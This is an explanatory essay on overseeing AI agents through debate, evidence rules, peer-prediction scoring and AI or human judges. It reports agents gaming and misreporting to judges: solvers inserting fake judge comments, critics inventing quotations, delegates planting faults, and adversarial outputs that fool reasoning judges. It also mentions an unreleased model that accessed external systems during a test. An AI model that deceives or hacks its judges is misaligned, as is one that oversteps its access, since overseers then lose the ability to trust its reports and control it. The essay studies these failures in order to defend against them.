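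Suppose the payment software has three routes, each equally likely to work or fail. The company should approve the software if at least two work, but the delegate has time to demonstrate only one. If the company approves after seeing any route work, it is wrong whenever exactly one route works, which is 37.5% of the time. If it approves only after seeing the first route work, it is wrong 25% of the time, and no rule has a lower error rate.

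The company also has no reason to break this second rule. If it sees the first route work, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the others works too, so it wants to approve. If the delegate can't demonstrate the first route, there is a 25% chance that both of the others work, so the company wants to reject.

Glazer and Rubinstein also found that the listener never needs to decide at random, but this doesn't hold with two debaters. In one of Heckett and Conitzer's examples, a rule that sometimes tosses a coin picks the wrong side 5% of the time, while every rule with fixed verdicts is wrong at least 5.6% of the time. A principal that has an opinion about who is right may find it hard to leave the decision to a coin toss.

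*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) extends the result for a single adviser from yes-or-no decisions to a scale. Consider again a delegate that has proof of its program's quality three quarters of the time and wants the principal's estimate to be as high as possible. Without commitment, the principal's estimate after silence is 1/3. Suppose it could instead bind itself to an estimate s after silence. The delegate would hide any quality below s, and the principal's average squared error would be

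1/48 + (1/2 − s)²/4 + s³/4.

The error is lowest, at about 0.037, when the principal's estimate after silence is s = 1/3, which is the estimate it would have chosen without committing to a rule. If the principal committed to assuming the worst quality whenever a delegate stayed silent, every delegate with evidence would show it. But the principal would also give an estimate of zero to every program without documentation, and its error would rise to 0.083.

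Hart, Kremer and Perry's theorem requires that the adviser can show all its evidence and can imitate any type whose evidence it could show. It also covers only equilibria in which the adviser reveals everything if it has nothing to gain by hiding it. A limit on the number of quotations or tests can break the first condition. The estimate must also be on a scale where, roughly, the principal does worse the further the estimate moves in either direction from the one that is best for the principal.

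In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) proved a similar result for several agents. It could apply to a company dividing its computing budget between AI agents, each of which can prove facts about its own project. The result requires that each agent can present everything it could prove, and that what one agent knows is statistically independent of what the others know. The decision's value to the company must also separate into parts that each depend on one agent's information. Debate usually violates the independence assumption, because the delegate and the rival have evidence about the same program.

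These theorems all require evidence. With cheap talk, being able to commit can help a great deal even with one adviser. In the first spending example, the principal cut its loss from 1/36 to 1/144 by promising to accept the expert's choice.

### Scoring agents against each other

Even if nobody can establish the right answer, a principal can commit to rewarding agents according to how their reports fit together. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, adapted here to software, two AI reviewers examine a program and then vote on whether to approve it. The program is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, neither reviewer finds a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one of them, chosen at random, finds the fault. The company wants both to vote for approval if the program is sound and against it if the program is faulty, but each reviewer always prefers to vote for approval.

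A reviewer that found nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other also found nothing. A reviewer that found the fault is certain that the other did not. The company knows this, so it can treat each report as a forecast of the other reviewer's report and score it. The score is twice the probability that the forecast gave to what the other reviewer reported, minus the sum of the squares of the forecast's probabilities:

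| Reviewer's report | Score if the other reports nothing | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault found | 1 | −1 |

When the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer that found nothing has an expected score of 5/9 if it says so and 1/3 if it invents a fault. A reviewer that found the fault has an expected score of 1 if it reports it and 7/9 if it hides it. Telling the truth raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases, and the company never has to find out whether the program is sound.

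The rest of the reward makes the reviewers vote as the company wants. It cancels the benefit each reviewer gets from voting for approval and imposes an unlimited penalty on any reviewer that votes against the outcome the reports call for. If the company didn't cancel that benefit, it would have to multiply the scores by at least 4.5G, where G is a reviewer's gain from hiding the fault, because the reviewer would lose only 2/9 of the multiplier by hiding it.

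The multiplier grows quickly if the two kinds of reviewer have similar expectations. Suppose one kind expects the other reviewer to report nothing with probability 0.90, and the second kind expects this with probability 0.92. A reviewer then gains only 0.0008 by telling the truth, so the multiplier must be 1,250G. Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards are free and unlimited. This is more plausible for a number in a training program than for money, but large multipliers magnify any mistake about what the agents expect.

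The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium but doesn't rule out other equilibria. In the software example, one reviewer could always report a fault while the other never does. The first would score 1 every time and would get only 7/9 by reporting nothing. The second would score 1/9 and would get −1 by reporting a fault. Neither gains by changing its report, so this is also an equilibrium, and in it the company rejects every program and is wrong half the time. The first reviewer also scores higher than the 2/3 it would average if both were honest.

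Qiu and colleagues use a separate weak model, which they call the expert, to supply the predictions, so the designer doesn't need to know what each agent expects. They proved that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, no equilibrium gives any agent a higher average payoff than the honest one, although dishonest equilibria may still exist.

Retraining a deceptive model without any right answers restored more of its accuracy when the training used scores from a 135-million-parameter expert than when it used verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

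The scores are less reliable when many agents deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four copies of the same model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more of the copies were deceptive. Results were better with a 360-million-parameter expert, but mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. Even then, an agent usually scored higher if it alone switched to honesty.

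The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer that committed to these scores for every subject could reward wrong answers in some, so it should first test the scores on questions with known answers from the same subject.

### Training rewards and deployment decisions

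A reward rule written into a training program is a commitment for the length of the run, because the program applies it to every answer and nobody reconsiders it when a particular result looks harsh. The agents don't need to believe an announcement, because the rewards they receive shape their behaviour. Developers can still change the rule between runs, and human raters whose standards drift don't apply a fixed rule at all. A fixed rule also means agents can learn to exploit any mistake the judge keeps making.

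A person deciding whether to release a program as a deadline approaches has usually not committed to a decision rule. Suppose the company does announce that it will reject any program the rival objects to. The rival objects to 60% of faulty programs and 3% of sound ones, and releasing a faulty program harms the company twice as much as a delay. If half of all programs are faulty, 95% of the programs the rival objects to are faulty, so it is in the company's interest to follow its rule.

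Now suppose the rule works, so the delegate stops planting faults and only 2% of programs are faulty. An objection is then right only 29% of the time, and the company does better in each case by ignoring it. The same is true whenever fewer than about 4.8% of programs are faulty, because an objection is then more likely to be wrong than right. Once the delegate learns that a company deciding case by case will overrule these objections, it can start planting faults again.

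An outside penalty for overruling objections can make the rule believable. When 2% of programs are faulty, a penalty of 42% of the loss from a delay is enough. As faults become extremely rare, the penalty needed approaches the full loss from a delay.

The company can also separate the delegate's reward from the release decision. It could release a program despite an objection and still give the delegate the low reward that the rule requires. The company loses almost nothing by doing this, so it is easier to promise than a delay. But it works only if the delegate cares about its reward. A delegate that wants its code to run on the company's systems for some other reason will respond to the release decision instead.

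Bergemann and colleagues point out that their single-round model leaves out the possibility that a designer revises its rules after seeing what the agents did. Developers routinely do this when they retrain an AI model or change its permissions. An agent that expects such revisions has a reason to consider how its behaviour now will affect the next rules.

### What OpenAI has bound itself to do

Published safety policies partly show how far a laboratory has committed itself to acting on an objection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report on the policy, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes two ways to stop a model during research. The work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and OpenAI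 can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The automatic stop is a commitment in the economists' sense, as long as nobody switches it off, because it takes effect without anyone deciding whether stopping is worthwhile. The 35-second limit makes an order effective, but someone still has to decide to give it. Many objections from a rival AI agent would also need someone to decide, because a monitor can detect an internet connection but can't automatically settle a dispute about whether a safety argument has a hidden flaw.

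Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about safeguards. The company's leaders "can approve or reject" these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The leaders may therefore overrule an objection from the group, although the committee's oversight could make that harder.

OpenAI can also rewrite its policies. In August 2026 it was replacing its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, which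 are evidence-based arguments about risk, "an aspirational north star" and expects its guidelines to evolve. Revising rules makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but a company is not committed to a rule it can change whenever the rule becomes inconvenient.

A legal duty is harder to escape than a company's own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, deals with models covered by the European Union's AI Act and leaves the company's own, sometimes stricter, practices to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can relax those stricter practices without breaking the law, so they depend more on its willingness to keep following them.

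OpenAI does sometimes accept large costs for safety. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, as eWeek reported. In September it decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A record of such decisions can partly replace a binding rule because it leads others to expect similar ones. The record is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the objection came from an AI agent that is often wrong, or if a competitor were about to release a similar model.

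### Measuring whether objections count

Let c be the share of upheld objections that the principal acts on. Suppose that when it overrules one, the work goes ahead and the delegate pays no penalty. As before, d and f are the rates at which the rival objects to faulty and sound work, G is what the delegate gains if faulty work passes, and L is its loss when an objection succeeds. The delegate has no reason to submit faulty work if

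c(d − f)L ≥ (1 − cd)G.

If d is 60% and f is 10%, the penalty needed is 0.8 times the gain when the principal acts on every objection, 2.8 times when it acts on half of them, and almost 19 times when it acts on one in ten.

Developers can estimate c with drills. They should first write down the rule, then put sound programs and programs with known faults through the ordinary release process. The decision-makers should face real deadlines and not know which programs belong to the drill, and a separate safeguard should stop any faulty program before it reaches customers. Developers should record how often decisions follow the rule when a delay would do little harm and when it would do a lot. They should also check the training logs to see whether the delegate received the reward the rule required.

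A second experiment can test whether the delegate responds to the principal's record. Developers can show one copy of the delegate a history in which the principal followed every objection, and another copy a history in which the principal overruled objections near deadlines. If the second copy submits more faulty work near deadlines than the first, the exceptions are weakening the rule.

The inequality should hold for the lowest value of c that developers find in any situation the delegate can recognise. Using the average value isn't enough, because a delegate that knows the company ignores objections in the last week before a launch can wait until then to submit its faulty work.

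## Whether the judge is competent enough

In most of the economists' models, the principal draws the right conclusion from every message. A real judge, whether human or AI, may do this badly. It has to allow for each side showing only what helps its case, check the claims it can, and ignore features such as length and confidence, which a liar can easily copy.

Allowing for selection is hard because the judge can see the same evidence whether or not the delegate selected it. Suppose a sound program passes any given test 95% of the time and a faulty one passes 50% of the time. If the judge picks three tests, a sound program is nearly seven times as likely as a faulty one to pass them all. If the delegate instead runs 20 tests and shows the judge three passes, they are almost no evidence that the program is sound, because a faulty program will nearly always pass at least three tests out of 20.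 A rival can help by showing the failures, which is why opposed parties can make up for an unsophisticated judge in Milgrom and Roberts's model. But a rival can't make the judge check anything, or stop it from preferring the longer argument.

Random mistakes by the judge only add noise to the agents' rewards. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can lead to judge hacking, in which an agent rewarded according to the verdict learns to cause them.

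### Human judges

Carro and colleagues chose ten little-known developments, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. Two AI debaters each defended one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words. In the main version of the experiment, participants chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. In total, 507 people took part in five versions, including a consultancy and two kinds of group discussion.

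Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. The gain from debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but with about 100 people in each version, 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The judges in the debate version also started with lower accuracy than those in the consultancy version, so they had more room to improve.

Confident judges were right more often. Across the debate and human discussion groups, 61.3% of judgments after the debate were right, rising to 74.0% among those that people made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A principal could therefore act on confident verdicts and look more closely at the rest, but the rest would be a large share, since only 27.6% of judgments reached a confidence of 85. An agent can also learn to make judges more confident. In the consultancies, the judges became more confident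 without becoming more accurate.

These debaters had no training in winning over judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side deliberately uses tricks. Using four detective stories with known culprits, they had one AI debater accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four techniques: anchoring the judge on early information, padding the argument, committing logical fallacies, or adding jargon. They used each technique for the side accusing the culprit in half of the rewritten debates and for the other side in the rest. Each of the 369 human judges saw one debate and received a $0.50 bonus for picking the right side.

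The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant alone, because relatively few people saw each one.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the manipulating side and moved none away. The tricks they tested were therefore more effective than average, though training a debater would select for effective tricks too. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or the padding, which might have reduced the effect. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts might produce a larger effect.

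Average accuracy can hide a judge's susceptibility to manipulation. Suppose a judge is right 65% of the time without manipulation, and a trick shifts its verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side uses it. The judge is then right 73.6% of the time when the honest side uses the trick and 56.4% when the dishonest side does. If both sides use it equally often, the average is still 65%.

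AI systems can be more persuasive than the debaters in these experiments needed to be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved people's views on policy 4.6 points further than elite human debaters did. Its advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the AI had to write short messages at human speed.

### AI judges

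People can't judge every debate in a long training run, so the judge will often be an AI model. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges without assigning the judges any beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The AI judges were right about 80% of the time before reading anything, so they had less to gain than the human judges, which may partly explain these results.

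Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start with a particular view of each topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 started with the wrong view, it chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. When it started with the right view, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Debate therefore seemed to strengthen whichever belief the model already had. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro started with the wrong view, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the judges both to answer from an assigned perspective and to change their minds if the argument was good enough, so some may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

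Debate may help only if the judge is capable enough. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above a capability threshold. This fits their earlier finding that the judge must check the critic's objections instead of repeating them.

### Training against a fixed judge

A judge that does well on ordinary arguments can still do badly once an agent has trained against it. Suppose a judge reliably gets 1% of random questions wrong. If an agent has 100 ways to argue for a false claim, each leading to a different question, there is a 63% chance that the judge gets at least one of those questions wrong. With 500 ways, the chance is over 99%. Training can find the arguments that lead to those errors because it reinforces whatever the judge rewards.

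AI judges are especially likely to misjudge an answer when they have no correct solution to compare it with. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that such a judge's verdict on an answer it has seen is not a reliable indicator of whether the answer is right. A wrong answer can be plausible, and a model can learn during training to make its answers more plausible.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how quickly this happens. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using rewards from eight AI judges in 12 pairings of model and judge. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any pairing. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points when Wang rewarded it for answers that were actually correct.

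For the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, 150 steps of training had these effects:

| Judge | New answers the judge accepted, before and after | New answers that were right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% and 100% | 33% and 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% and 91% | 33% and 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% and 58% | 33% and 33% |

The wrong answers the judges accepted were mostly fluent and almost right. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger model worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted that answer. That judge did best of the three in the table, but the share of the smaller model's wrong answers it accepted still rose from 16% to 47%.

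Wang planned two comparisons to test whether a judge resists accepting wrong answers for longer when it is further ahead of the agent. In both, the judge with the bigger lead gave in sooner. In one comparison, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. After only about 26 steps, the 3-billion-parameter judge was accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, while the 7-billion-parameter judge took about 90 steps to reach that point.

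The judge's skill seemed to matter more. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start usually accepted fewer extra wrong answers by the end, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings. Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of its lead. The agents were also tiny, and most of the judges were larger than the model they were judging, so the study can't show how a judge copes with a much more capable agent. Still, it suggests that developers should measure the judge's errors instead of assuming that a large lead will protect the judge.

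Giving the judge more time to reason helps, but it can make hacking harder to notice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. It reports that agents trained with the reasoning judges also earned high scores from a stronger reference judge, but did so by learning to produce adversarial outputs. These outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that relies on an AI judge. A developer who checked for hacking with a second AI judge could therefore have concluded that training had gone well.

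### Adding a critic to the training

In a debate, a rival has a reason to point out the agent's tricks to the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects a weak judge during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge provides the rewards. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

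In the comparison runs, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate runs, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour of the solution, and the critic's was the rest. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only for measurement, except in separate runs that rewarded the model for right answers.

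Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. The solver also used an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

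With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the solver trained on true answers, so adding the critic closed about 45% of that gap.

The lasting accuracy is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch of training examples trained the solver. The solver therefore changed less at each step, which might explain some of the delay in hacking.

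### Restraining the critic

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then kept the contest balanced by setting limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising critiques that went over. They consider judge hacking the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players in some way.

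A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limits can exclude valid criticism. They also didn't make the critic honest. In one version, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on getting them rejected, and by late in training it rarely confirmed any. It found real gaps in the solver's reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problems' wording. With a 150-word limit, it began to use bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the contest.

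Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. A single critique no longer protected it as well. When they added a third turn, in which the solver answered the critic, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and one critique. The extra turn made no difference with the normal judge. This suggests that rebuttals are most useful to a judge that can't work out the answer itself.

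In the debates with the weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, while the solver replied in capital letters. Software that checks quotations could have caught some of this. The results also show that debate can train a better solver without producing debates that a principal should trust. A developer who plans to use the solver alone may accept that, but a principal who reads the debate before approving payment software also needs honest arguments.

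Another experiment suggests that the judge was the main obstacle. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. When they asked the same model to classify the solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately, so learning to recognise the truth was much easier for it than learning to convince this judge.

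### Why another debate experiment went worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, which also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The solver's accuracy improved, but so did the critic's ability to exploit the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in harsh and emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When each side had an extra turn, the critic first agreed that the solution was correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

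One difference between the experiments is how capable the models were at the start. Wells and colleagues' solver could already answer most of the problems in their easier dataset, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words. In the Gemini experiment, the model still had to learn both how to solve the problems and how to criticise solutions. This difference could affect what the critic practises. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections has to get most of its rewards by attacking correct work, whereas if 30% are wrong, it can gain much more by finding real mistakes.

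Wells and colleagues also let their critic write several hundred words, far more than the 150-word limit that kept the Gemini critic in check. The two experiments therefore agree more than their headline results suggest, because in both, a critic allowed to write at length learned to exploit the judge.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each question and favouring the ones the judge liked best. On programming tasks, this made solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critique reversed the effect. Adding a rebuttal as well raised accuracy further on these tasks but lowered it on formal proofs. Favouring the most effective critiques, which imitates training the critic, made no measurable difference.

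Kenton and colleagues found instead that a fixed critic was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because choosing among 50 solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run, which gives the solver time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from only 28 questions, and its researchers suggest that the benefit of training the critic might appear under stronger pressure.

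### Juries

A group of judges may be harder to exploit than a single one. The classic argument is Condorcet's jury theorem. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 71% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is wrong more often than right, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

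Judge hacking pushes a jury towards the case where each judge is wrong more often than right. The judges may be right 60% of the time on ordinary claims, but an agent that can choose its claims will look for the ones they tend to get wrong. On those claims, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata, whose work Carro and colleagues discuss, argue that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates. A delegate would do this by splitting its claim so that the dispute ends in a question the judge gets wrong. They suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk, because an argument that exploits one judge's mistake may fail with another. A jury does not reduce the risk in this way if its members share the same bias.

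Carro and colleagues tested the idea by combining the verdicts of their human judges. Majority voting was 43.1% accurate before the debates and 62.5% accurate afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised those figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the second of which was the highest accuracy in the human experiments. Most of the improvement after the debates came from the debates themselves. Individual judges in the same groups were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so majority voting added only about one point and weighting by confidence about four.

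Discussion between human judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer through discussion, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they were free to disagree, an outnumbered copy gave in to the majority 25.8% of the time if it was right and 17.7% of the time if it was wrong.

Panels of different AI models did better. A correct judge in the minority of a three-member panel gave in 18.7% of the time, and an incorrect one 25.8%. In panels of seven judges picked from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues had also given these judges different personalities, so they can't tell whether the variety of models or of personalities made the difference. In general, panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

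The reason that more judges add so little is that they make the same mistakes. Suppose K judges are each wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the share of judges who are wrong as

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

If the judges' errors are independent, using seven judges cuts this variance to a seventh of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, seven judges reduce it by only 43%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. In *SLMJury*'s tests, the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

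How a jury combines its members' views also matters when an agent has learned to exploit one of them. If the jury averages numerical scores, a single corrupted member can in principle shift the result by any amount. *RoPoLL* proposes a more robust average that can withstand corruption of up to half of the jury. This would help against a trick that works on a few judges but not against one that works on most of them, and an agent trained against the whole jury has a reason to look for the second kind.

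### A limit on the errors that agents can find

Carro and colleagues note that their experiments measure judges' average performance when debaters argue for statements the researchers assigned. A delegate under oversight may choose its own claims and arguments, so the judge has to be good enough even on those that are hardest to judge.

For each kind of claim, let α be the share of false claims that the judge accepts and β the share of true claims that it rejects. Both are measured after the agents have trained to exploit the judge. The verdict carries information about a kind of claim only if α + β is less than 1. If the sum is 1, the judge accepts false claims at the same rate as true ones.

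A judge can fail this test even when its average accuracy is high. Suppose 90% of claims about the payment software concern ordinary functions, and the judge makes the wrong decision on 4% of them, whether they are true or false. The other 10% concern payments that arrive at the same moment. The judge accepts 90% of the true claims about these payments and 90% of the false ones, so α + β is 1. If half the claims in each group are true, the judge's overall accuracy is 91.4%. But a delegate can hide a flaw by putting it in the code for simultaneous payments, where the judge is as likely to accept a false claim as a true one.

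The judge's errors must also be rare enough for the delegate to prefer honesty. With G again as its gain from a false claim that passes and L as its loss from a rejection, the earlier condition for deterrence becomes, for every kind of claim the delegate can choose,

(1 − α − β)L ≥ αG.

If the judge rejects 10% of true claims and the penalty equals the gain, it can accept at most 45% of false claims. If the penalty is a quarter of the gain, the limit is 18%. These limits only remove the incentive to lie. If a single accepted falsehood could do serious harm, the principal will need a judge that accepts a much smaller share of false claims.

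To measure these rates, developers can train a separate copy of the delegate, on tasks with known answers, to get false claims past the judge. They should also train a copy of the rival to get true claims rejected, since critics exploit judges too. At regular intervals, they should record α and β for each kind of claim and keep the worst result. They should test with the same word limits, quotation checks and number of turns that they plan to use in practice, because changing these can change who can exploit the judge.

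One training run isn't enough to assess a judge, because results can vary widely between runs. In Wang's four runs with the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger model, one judge reached the halfway point after 51 steps, two took about 90, and the fourth had not reached it after 150. Developers also need a large sample of each kind of claim. To be 95% confident that the judge accepts no more than 1% of the false claims an agent has learned to make, they need to test it on about 300 such claims and find that it accepts none.

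Developers can retrain the judge to resist the tricks they discover, but they then have to train new agents against it. In each round, they should train the agents until α and β stop rising. If α and β are still rising when time or money runs out, the test has established only a minimum for the judge's errors, not the maximum that the requirement calls for.
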